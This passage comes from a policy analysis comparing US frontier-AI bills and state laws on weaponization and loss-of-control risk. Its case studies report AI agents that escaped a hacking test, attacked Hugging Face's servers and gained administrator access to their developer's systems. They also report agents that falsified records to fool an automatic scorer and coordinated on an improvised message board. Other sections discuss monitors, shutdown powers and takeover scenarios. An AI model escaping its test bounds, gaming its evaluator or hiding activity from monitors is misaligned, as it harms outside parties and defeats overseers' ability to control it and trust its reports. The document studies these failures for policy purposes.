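The state laws cover a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down several hospitals, closely directing each step, and 60 patients die. That clause would not apply because the criminal supervised the model, and the weapons clause does not mention cyber weapons. If the model also stayed under its user's control, the attack would fall outside all three parts of the definition. The FRONTIER Act closes much of this gap by adding "cyber weapon" to its list, although it doesn't define the term, and the model's help would again have to be unavailable to the public.

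S. 2938 classifies weapons cases by attacker rather than by weapon. Its clause fits an enemy state or a foreign terrorist group. The weaponization argument is usually about domestic doomsday cults and lone killers, and the clause fits them less well unless "another adversary of the United States Government" includes them.

The choice of wording also affects state law, because the FRONTIER Act would displace state rules on frontier-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The operative clause is a little less clear, since it bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations, and California's are already in force. Anthropic argues that Congress should override state law only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's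 own framework.

### Loss of control as a risk and as an incident

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act count a model "evading" human control as a catastrophic risk only if there is a foreseeable and material risk that it would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The harm doesn't have to have happened, but it has to be foreseeable, and it is difficult to foresee harm from a system doing something nobody predicted.

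The threshold does not distinguish between 51 serious injuries and human extinction. An earlier version of SB 53 required more than 100 people, according to a bill analysis for the California State Assembly. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and made 17 others ill, so they would not meet the current casualty threshold. The Tokyo subway attack killed 13 and would qualify if at least 38 of the thousands injured were seriously hurt.

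Harm must also come from "a single incident", so a hundred separate break-ins with one death each might not qualify, even though a worm that ruined one hospital network might. The definition excludes gradual disempowerment, in which people lose power over years without any one disaster. S. 2938 comes closest to covering it, because its list of adverse incidents includes a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets.

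Under the state laws, a developer has to report a loss of control or stolen model weights only if the incident causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, so a developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model and any theft of its weights. Officials could then hear about failures before anyone was hurt. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer could reasonably wonder whether it has to report an agent that opens a forbidden web page.

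S. 2938 defines a "loss-of-control scenario" very broadly. The term includes any case in which an AI system "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that writes 120 words when its operator asked for 100 would qualify. This breadth is less harmful than it would be in a law that punished such events, because the bill mainly uses the definition to tell federal testers what to look for. Testers would learn little about catastrophe by counting every departure from instructions, so they would have to decide for themselves which failures matter.

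S. 2938 also defines artificial superintelligence as a system that works autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and could modify itself in ways that might escape human control. The last part of the definition includes the words "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity". This makes danger part of the term's meaning, even though people disagree mainly about whether such a system would be dangerous.

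### How much risk would be acceptable

Unlike the state laws, the FRONTIER Act sets an acceptable level of risk for the largest developers. Precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Licensed outside organizations, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, would judge this at least every six months.

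This is a form of cost-benefit analysis, but it compares total benefits with total risk. The invented company has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, which a $200 million safeguard would remove. If its model is worth $50 billion a year to society, the model passes the test without the safeguard, because $50 billion is far more than the expected loss of $1 billion.

By the same arithmetic, the model would pass until the yearly chance of disaster reached 5%, which means about a 40% chance of at least one disaster in ten years. The bill does not require verifiers to multiply probabilities by dollars, so a cautious verifier could be stricter and give extra weight to the worst outcomes. But the test would still allow more risk for more useful models, and smarter-than-human AI might be extremely useful. A better test would also require every precaution whose benefit exceeds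 its cost.

The benefits are also "anticipated", and companies tend to be optimistic about their products. Most fines in this part of the bill are for procedural failures, such as refusing a verifier access or missing a report. The bill lists no fine for inadequate precautions, although later regulations could require a developer to correct them. If a verifier finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

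### Two test cases

The table shows whether a developer would have to report each of two events, assuming the law was in force and covered the developer. In the first, a model contributes to a biological attack that kills 60 people. In the second, agents escape a test and hack a company without hurting anyone, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026.

| Text | Biological attack that kills 60 | Agents hack a company, no casualties |
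|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, within 15 days, if the help was expert-level and not already public | Probably not |
| RAISE Act, SB 315 | Same, within 72 hours | Probably not |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, within 10 days | Within 5 days, if the Code applies to an unreleased model |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, within 72 hours, if the help was not publicly available | Yes, within 72 hours |
| S. 2938 | No specific duty to report | No specific duty to report |
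| AI Kill Switch Act | Within 15 days, if the model's conduct "causes" the deaths | Within 15 days, if the hack was "outside" structured testing |

#### The biological attack

Sixty deaths would pass the casualty threshold in every bill or statute that has one, but the developer would first have to learn that its model was involved. A company that runs the model on its own servers could search its records once the police gave it a name, but one that had published the weights would have no such records. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so an open-weight developer might never have to report anything.

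The state laws and the FRONTIER Act also require the model's contribution to be "material." Suppose the attacker was a trained virologist who used the model to check a few calculations. The same 60 people would be dead, but the developer could argue that the attack would have succeeded without the model. The developer could also argue that the risk was not foreseeable because its tests had not revealed the ability. That defense would reward weak testing, although the duty to publish risk assessments partly offsets this incentive.

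The three state laws regulate disclosure and compliance and do not punish developers for deaths, so a developer that had followed its own framework and reported on time would owe no penalty. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million in California. In New York, and in Illinois according to Latham & Watkins, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Victims would have to rely on ordinary tort law, despite its limits.

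The attacker might also have used a biological design tool too small and specialized to count as a frontier model. Its developer would then have no duty under any of the American texts.

The AI Kill Switch Act fits this case poorly because it has no weapons clause. A covered incident includes conduct by an AI system that its developer or operator did not intend and that "causes" at least 10 deaths. The developer surely didn't intend to help a murderer. But a court might find that the person who made and released the pathogen caused the deaths and that the model only assisted. The phrase "materially contribute", which the state laws and the FRONTIER Act use, would remove most of the doubt.

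#### The agents that escaped

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack fits the law's description of the danger well, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful supervision. But the law's main grounds for reporting do not apply, because the attack did not kill or injure anyone and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

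The remaining ground for reporting is deception. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not occur in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception, so that exception might not apply. Some agents did falsify records, but mostly to fool an automatic scorer, and investigators saw little sign that the agents wanted to deceive people. OpenAI could therefore have argued that it had no duty to report the attack. The argument for incident reporting is that officials learn from near misses, but this definition can exclude a very instructive one.

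The answer is clearer under the FRONTIER Act because loss of control is reportable by itself. OpenAI noticed on July 19 that agents had attacked its own research systems, so it would have had until about July 22 to tell the government. It announced its role on July 21 anyway. The bill could have mattered more in late June, when a monitoring tool detected agents using an improvised message board. If that counted as a loss of control, officials would have heard about it more than a week before the attack on Hugging Face began.

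The EU Code calls for a first report within five days when a model is involved in a serious cyberattack. However, the AI Act largely exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and most of this attack came from an unreleased model.

#### The exclusion for structured testing

The AI Kill Switch Act counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". This appears to exclude the attack on Hugging Face, which otherwise looks like an ideal case for the bill, because OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. The bill is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so its drafters probably did not have this case in mind.

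The exclusion makes sense for ordinary research. Laboratories deliberately tempt models to resist shutdown, and if they had to report each time a model did so, they would have a reason to run fewer experiments. It is less clear how the exclusion applies when a test affects outside systems. It could cover everything an agent does while the test is running, in which case the bill would not cover the attack, or it could stop applying once the agents reached someone else's servers.

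The second reading seems better because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company facing a shutdown order would have a strong reason to argue for the broader meaning. Congress could settle this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects a computer or person outside the test.

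Even then, the bill might not cover the model. A covered company must make "such technology" available to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. An unreleased research model has no customers and earns nothing. The text can be read as applying the revenue test to each system separately, which would exempt that model and any new model in its first year. It can also be read as giving a company that qualifies through its existing products duties for all its large systems, which would cover OpenAI's research model. The FRONTIER Act and the state laws avoid this problem by expressly including risks from a developer's internal use of its models.

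### Emergency orders

Both House bills would let a cabinet secretary order a company to stop a model, but at different times. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that a covered incident "has occurred". Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which can exist before anything has gone wrong.

Suppose a company's tests show that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and the company plans to release it tomorrow. The Commerce Secretary could block the release under the FRONTIER Act. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security Secretary would have to wait for an incident, which in this case might be an attack. The act suggests that companies build gradual controls for use when there is credible evidence of a risk, but it doesn't let the Secretary order their use on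 that evidence alone.

Suppose a model already on sale hides its actions from a monitor but has harmed nobody. The AI Kill Switch Act counts this as a covered incident and requires no minimum damage, so the Secretary could order a proportionate response at once. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could act only on evidence that the behavior might lead to a catastrophe above the act's threshold. The FRONTIER Act's power is therefore better suited to weapons, where one release can do irreversible harm, while the Kill Switch Act's suits early signs of lost control, provided the incidents start small.

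The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of great harm. Read literally, the risk must be present or impending, but the harm could be years away. A Secretary who accepted the control argument could then stop the training of a superintelligent system long before it was finished. A court, however, might give more weight to the ordinary meaning of "imminent".

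The procedures give the company different protections.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the order can stop | Development, release or internal use | Operation of the system or access to it |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time | No time limit |
| First appeal | Hearing, with a decision within 30 days of the request | Petition within 48 hours, with a decision within five days |
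| Court review | After a final order, except on constitutional grounds | Within 60 days of the order |
| Maximum penalty for disobeying | $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison if willful | $20 million a day |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, without notice if the danger leaves no time to give it. The Secretary has to justify the order at any hearing the company requests, but most legal challenges have to wait for a final order, so a company could be offline for 45 days before a court considered whether the Secretary had the facts right. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company can go to court sooner. But if the Secretary doesn't respond to its petition within five days, the petition fails automatically.

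Neither a FRONTIER order nor an order under the AI Kill Switch Act works well on open weights. A FRONTIER order covers modified versions of the model, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, not a stranger who downloaded the model and runs it alone. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a company to be able to shut its system down, which is impossible for copies on other people's computers. Its definition of a covered company seems aimed at companies that sell access over the internet.

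The FRONTIER Act would also limit the government. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to the Commerce Department's use of export controls to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026. LawAI, a group that studies AI and the law, called the result a de facto licensing regime and considered federal legislation urgent.

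In some ways, the bill would have improved on the June order. The Secretary would have had to give the reasons, describe how Anthropic could get the order lifted, and send Congress a copy within three days. But the bill requires only final orders to be published, so the public could again go several weeks without an explanation.

The Secretary could also avoid the new procedure by giving a different reason, because the FRONTIER Act restricts only actions that rest, at least in substantial part, on an imminent catastrophic risk. The June letter, for example, cited the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services. If officials relied on that risk, Anthropic would have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk had been a substantial part of the real reason.

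## What each argument asks for, and where the remedies conflict

The bills differ partly because the two dangers call for different remedies. A government worried about people with bad intentions would control who can use the most capable models. A government worried that a system might escape its developer's control would regulate whether the developer builds the system at all, and what happens inside the company before any customer can use it. Many measures reduce both dangers, but some reduce one while leaving the other unchanged or making it worse.

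### Sorting the measures

| Measure | Effect on weaponization | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Shows what help a model can give an attacker | Shows whether a model can evade its operators |
| Reporting incidents | Alerts others to attackers' methods | Alerts officials to early failures |
| Securing model weights | Keeps out thieves | Makes it harder for a system to copy itself elsewhere |
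| Checking customers and filtering answers | Main barrier to misuse | Little |
| Limiting open weights | Keeps safeguards in place | Keeps shutdown possible |
| Controlling chip exports | Slows hostile states and groups | Limits how many organizations could build a dangerous system |
| Tests before training continues | Little, unless someone steals the model | Can stop a dangerous system before anyone finishes it |
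| Monitoring and shutting down internal systems | Little | Main defense during development |
| Pause or ban | Stops new models but leaves old ones in use | Prevents the dangerous system, if everyone complies |

Testing, incident reporting and weight security can address both weaponization and loss of control, but the details differ. Just before release, a company can test whether a model will help with weapons and add a filter if it does. It has to test for loss of control earlier because staff use a model before customers do, and a filter on customers' questions doesn't limit what the model does on its own. Tests for loss of control are also less reliable, since a model may behave better when it recognizes a test.

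Weight security usually means protecting a model's weights from spies and criminals. But OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's own research systems in July 2026, so developers also have to keep models from accessing their own weights.

Chip controls serve both arguments too, though less directly. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now the AI chief at Meta, compare AI chips with uranium, a scarce material that governments can track. They propose monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and using chips that report their location, so that terrorist groups and small pariah states could not collect many of them. The weaponization argument appears in the full title of a bipartisan Senate bill on exports, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (LegiScan, 2026), which refers to "Weaponizable Advanced Technology".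 The control argument also supports such rules, because governments have fewer organizations to watch if only a few have enough chips to build a superintelligent system.

### Trusted hands and concentrated power

The simplest way to keep a dangerous model from attackers is to let very few people use it, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners. Restricting a bug-finding model mainly hurts the organizations left out, but the few people with access to a superintelligent system might be able to dominate everyone else. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who fears that even if companies learn to control such systems, the systems will be "obedient to the commands and values of a tiny handful of people". Hendrycks and colleagues have a similar fear about governments,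 because they think AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime impossible to remove.

Restricting access also doesn't protect against a system that its own developer can't control. An unreleased model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and screening customers couldn't have prevented that.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, would do the opposite. In an August 2026 essay quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, he wrote that the way to avoid the risks of superintelligence is to "distribute it widely and give every person the ability to direct it." Wide distribution would make it harder for one company or government to dominate, but it would also arm everyone who wants to attack and rely on other people's AI to stop them. Such a defense is more plausible against cyberattacks than against pathogens. Zuckerberg also assumes that people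 will be able to direct a superintelligence, which proponents of the control argument doubt.

A government can ease this conflict by letting more people oversee a model than use it. Auditors, outside testers and courts can examine what a company does with a model without letting the public run it. This protects people from the company better than it protects them from the government, because the government usually chooses the auditors.

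### The race with China

President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He apparently meant AI in general, since he had just proposed replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes his policy toward it: "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

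Hendrycks and colleagues explain that winning might matter so much because advanced AI might locate nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or improve missile defense enough to remove an enemy's ability to strike back. They suggest that a country that alone had superintelligence could be as far ahead as the conquistadors were of the Aztecs. A lead over China would then protect against a hostile state's weapons. This is the weaponization argument with a government as the attacker, and it leads to fewer restrictions on American developers rather than more. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* notes that Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

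Racing speeds up the development that people worried about control want to slow. Which danger matters more depends on a few unknown quantities, but invented numbers can show how they interact. Suppose a superintelligent system escapes control 20% of the time if its builder races, and 5% of the time if its builder spends an extra year on safety. Suppose also that the United States finishes first 80% of the time if it and its rival both race or both slow down, but only 50% of the time if it slows down alone.

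| | People lose control | The rival builds superintelligence and controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 20% | 16% |
| Only the United States slows down | 12.5% | 40% |
| Both slow down | 5% | 19% |

If the United States slows down alone, the chance that people lose control falls by 7.5 percentage points and the chance of a rival's victory rises by 24. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if losing control is more than 3.2 times as bad as the rival's victory. If the extra year reduced the risk of escape only to 15%, losing control would have to be more than 9.6 times as bad. People who agree about both dangers can therefore still disagree about a pause if they disagree about how much an extra year would reduce the risk of escape.

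In this example, if both countries slow down, the chance of losing control falls by 15 percentage points, while the chance of a rival's victory rises by only three. An agreement is therefore better than racing unless the rival's victory is more than five times as bad as losing control, which is hard to believe if losing control could mean extinction. An agreement is difficult, though, because each side has to know whether the other is complying. Roll Call reports that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

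Some supporters of racing reply that a country with a lead can stop shortly before the dangerous point and use the lead to work on safety. But a company that stopped for six months could be overtaken by an American competitor one month behind. A rule that applied to all American developers would solve that problem, so the argument for a lead over China also partly supports domestic regulation.

### Models that anyone can download

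Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, so the useful decisions come before publication. The time available to make them depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI had estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in hacking. They are probably further behind the best closed models overall, because companies also have unreleased ones.

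Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If downloadable models lagged it by six to seven months, one with similar hacking skill would have appeared in October or November. By November 2, open-source maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Restricting the model to trusted users gave defenders a head start, but at that pace many of the flaws would remain unfixed when a similar model could be downloaded.

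These estimates also weaken the case for a US-only ban on publishing weights. An attacker who could not download Ergo could download Kimi, which is about three months ahead of it, so the American model's general ability adds little risk. A new American model could add more if it were better than the best Chinese one or unusually capable in biology. A rule requiring tests before publication would catch those cases without banning other models.

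Open models also make it harder for a few companies to control the technology, and Hugging Face used one to analyze the attack on its servers after commercial models had refused. For the control argument, the lag between closed and open models gives governments some warning. If a closed system proves able to resist shutdown and survive outside its developer's servers, governments may have only a few months before anyone can download something similar.

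### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the most extensive remedy based on the control argument. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of other advanced AI, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. They announced it on September 3, 2026, and introduced it three weeks later as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538.

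The bill's sponsors also use the weaponization argument. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites the OpenAI agents' attack and says AI-made viruses show how AI could help create bioweapons that kill tens of millions. Those viruses are probably the ones from the August work at Stanford and the Arc Institute, which infect bacteria. The bill's compute threshold could miss the biological design tools used in that work.

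#### Changing definitions

The definition in Sanders and Casar's bill changed between the announcement and the introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their first summary, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", systems that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Their September 23 release, which Orlando Advocate reprints in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains" or is able to destroy or disempower humanity. The Standard's account of the House bill matches the later version.

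Other definitions are narrower. The U.S. Senate bill S. 2938 also uses "match or exceed", but adds conditions about autonomy and self-modification. The Future of Life Institute's petition against superintelligence, which CBS News quotes, covers only systems that significantly outperform *all* humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. According to Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar has described the target more simply as AI that people can no longer control or turn off. Few people would defend building such a system, but a regulator could not tell from this description which systems to ban in advance.

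#### Whether the ban would cover existing models

The first version probably did cover some. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and that its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as AGI. Models already outscored virologists on questions in the virologists' own specialties. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs by computer, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* points out that models still make basic errors in projects with many steps.

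Neither summary specifies which humans a system has to match. Imagine a model that testers compare with people in 20 domains, with these invented results:

| Compared with | Domains where the model matches or exceeds them | Domains where it exceeds them |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adults | 18 | 16 |
| Specialists in each domain | 11 | 7 |

If the model is compared with typical adults, both versions ban it, because it exceeds them in 16 of 20 domains. If it is compared with specialists, it is probably banned under the first version, since 11 domains could well be "a broad range", but not under the second, since seven is fewer than half. Replacing "match or exceed" with "exceeds" therefore protects existing models only if regulators compare them with specialists. Congress could settle this by adding a few words to specify the comparison group.

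Existing models seem less likely to fall under the clause about disempowering humanity. Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* argued in March 2026 that AI is already superintelligent but uneven, and that people are uneven too, since chimpanzees have better working memory than humans. Even on that view, AI could take over the planet only if it also had lasting autonomy and memory, capable robots and an automated supply chain for making more AI.

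A separate part of the bill creates a bigger problem by banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds evading shutdown and making unauthorized cyberattacks. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. The objection seems right, since the sponsors' September release says that AI models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI.

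Supporters can answer that the bill is meant to deal with existing dangers, and that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities before taking harsher measures. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* also says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. But developers may be unable to remove some of these capabilities without ruining the model. For example, the skill that lets a model write a convincing villain also lets it write a convincing lie. The clause would work better if it specified how much ability counts, as Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons do, and whether officials should test a model with its safeguards on or off.

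#### The pause and the penalties

According to The Standard, the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, and the head of the department would adjust the figure every year. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier for the AI Kill Switch Act, that much computing costs about $5.6 million, which many companies far smaller than OpenAI can afford.

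During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that had not already been released. Read literally, the rule against modification would also stop developers from improving safeguards. For example, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began training its models to stop when a task is broken. The bill would need an exception for such work.

The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. A president could prolong it by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them with people who would write weak rules. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. Tom's Guide reports that the department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative.

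Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. HK01 reports that the ban extends to owning or funding a superintelligent system, and that other employees could be barred from the industry for ten years. The government could also close and dissolve a company, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Such severe penalties make the vague definitions more harmful, because cautious people would avoid lawful research close to what is banned.

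#### The case for and against the bill

Some of the bill's supporters work at the companies it would restrict. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and says "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support is notable because it goes against their financial interest, though a few signatures don't show what most of their colleagues think.

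The sponsors also point to the companies' promises. OpenAI and Meta said in 2025 that they would halt development if they could not make their systems safe enough, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders and Casar argue that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honor these commitments. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview and delay its general release weakens this claim. But each company decides for itself when its condition for halting has been met, which supports Casar's view that the government should decide instead.

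In a statement from ITIF (2026), the think tank's president, Daniel Castro, called the ban a profound mistake because more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. This objection is strong against the pause, which would stop useful models along with dangerous ones, but weaker against a narrow ban on superintelligence, because less capable systems could still provide many of these benefits.

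Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized the AI industry, accepts much more of the sponsors' case. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and says a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. A permanent ban would remain in force even if researchers learned to control superintelligent systems, unless Congress repealed it. Congress could avoid this by stating what evidence would end the ban, although nobody yet knows what evidence would be enough.

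The bill partly addresses the worry about acting alone by directing the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls, an approach Casar compares with Cold War treaties. But the domestic ban and pause would take effect whether or not other countries agreed. If the United States stopped completely and Chinese developers kept their pace, the best open models would reach the American frontier in about three months, by Raschka's estimate. The objection to acting alone is weaker for now against a ban on superintelligence itself, because no country has such a system yet and more time to negotiate would be valuable.

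### Deterrence between states

Hendrycks and colleagues think voluntary pauses cannot stop governments from seeking an advantage through AI. They propose restraining governments with threats and keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists. They call the threats Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

A state that races to build superintelligence could lose control of it and endanger every state, or keep control and have its rivals at its mercy. Either prospect gives rivals a reason to sabotage the project, with anything from a covert cyberattack on a training run to a missile strike on a data center. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the major powers are already in this position, and that they could make it more stable by explaining in advance how they would respond, letting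 rivals see into data centers, and building those data centers far from cities.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) improves on the simple race argument by treating an American project that escapes control as a danger to Americans as well as to China. It also does not depend on trust. But MAIM requires a state to strike before the danger is certain, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see.

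Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's superintelligence would do a state 1,000 units of harm, whether or not the rival controlled it. Sabotage always works but has a 20% chance of starting a war that would do 200 units of harm. The expected harm from sabotage is 40 units, so it is worthwhile whenever the state thinks the project has more than a 4% chance of succeeding or escaping control. At 4%, 24 of every 25 projects attacked would have done neither. If the state thought superintelligence was twice as harmful, the threshold would fall to 2%. Greater fear of superintelligence makes the threat of sabotage more believable, but it also makes mistaken attacks more likely.

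Hendrycks and colleagues recognize part of this difficulty, listing setting thresholds for escalation and monitoring rival projects among the problems that have no purely technical solution. AI also improves step by step, so there may be no clear point at which ordinary research becomes a bid for dominance. A careless company could lose control without making such a bid, as OpenAI did when it was only running a test.

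Their third aim, competitiveness, also conflicts with deterrence. They want governments to make more chips at home and adopt AI weapons, which would protect a country if its supply from Taiwan failed or a war broke out. But the same chips would make it easier for that country to attempt the breakthrough that its rivals are supposed to prevent.

An international ban like the one Sanders and Casar want could draw an agreed line between permitted and forbidden projects, which deterrence lacks, and deterrence could give states a reason to obey the ban. Wang, who helped write *Superintelligence Strategy*, has since moved some way toward Sanders and Casar's view. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 he warned that people might lose control of self-improving AI and urged the industry to question its assumption that superintelligence is inevitable.

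## How lawmakers have used the two arguments

Congress has heard both arguments since 2023. By early December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier models, but Congress had not. The federal record is mostly hearings, drafts and blocked bills, so it is better evidence of which arguments lawmakers were willing to make than of which ones could win a vote.

### The first hearings

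On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. He suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape, which is a concern about control. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, quoted Altman's earlier warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been referring to the effect on jobs.

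In July, Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the weaponization argument more concrete, telling the same subcommittee that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out a biological attack. Anthropic tightened its safeguards about two years later because it could no longer rule this out, though the largest laboratory trial found that AI gave novices no clear benefit. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell warned about loss of control at the same hearing but could not offer a comparable forecast. In September, Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, proposed a licensing body for advanced models.

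In April 2024 two Republican senators, Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, proposed a plan with the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King to deal with "extreme" AI risks. It covered biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats and left out loss of control. At that point, weaponization seemed to be an easier argument to make to Republicans than loss of control.

### SB 1047 and its veto

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, addressed both weaponization and loss of control. It covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and serious crimes by a model acting with little human oversight. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent such harm and to be able to shut down a model completely.

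The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not anyone was using a model in a risky setting. His point about small models is stronger for weaponization than for control, because a small biological design tool could help an attacker.

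Eight California Democrats in the US House had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, partly because they thought it gave too much weight to extreme misuse and hypothetical existential risks. One of them, Ro Khanna, co-sponsored the bill to ban superintelligence two years later. SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto, still covered weaponization and loss of control but relied on disclosure instead of a duty of care.

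### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, also combined the two arguments. Its *Why America Needs AI Legislation* (2023) called AI "both a safety and a security issue", because people could misuse AI systems and developers could lose control of them. It asked for a government registry of the hardware used to train AI, permits for frontier development, and strict liability for severe harm.

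The Center for AI Policy turned its ideas into model bills in 2024 and 2025. Its *Model Legislation* (2025) lists three routes to catastrophe: terrorists making biological weapons, AI destabilizing the international order until war breaks out, and AI escaping human oversight and taking over the world's resources. The group admitted that its bill was ambitious by congressional standards, but called it "something like the minimum" needed to protect humanity. Congress has not enacted any of the three measures from 2023. Mandatory testing, also in the 2025 bill, has done better politically, and Hawley and Blumenthal made it the center of S. 2938.

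### After the attack on Hugging Face

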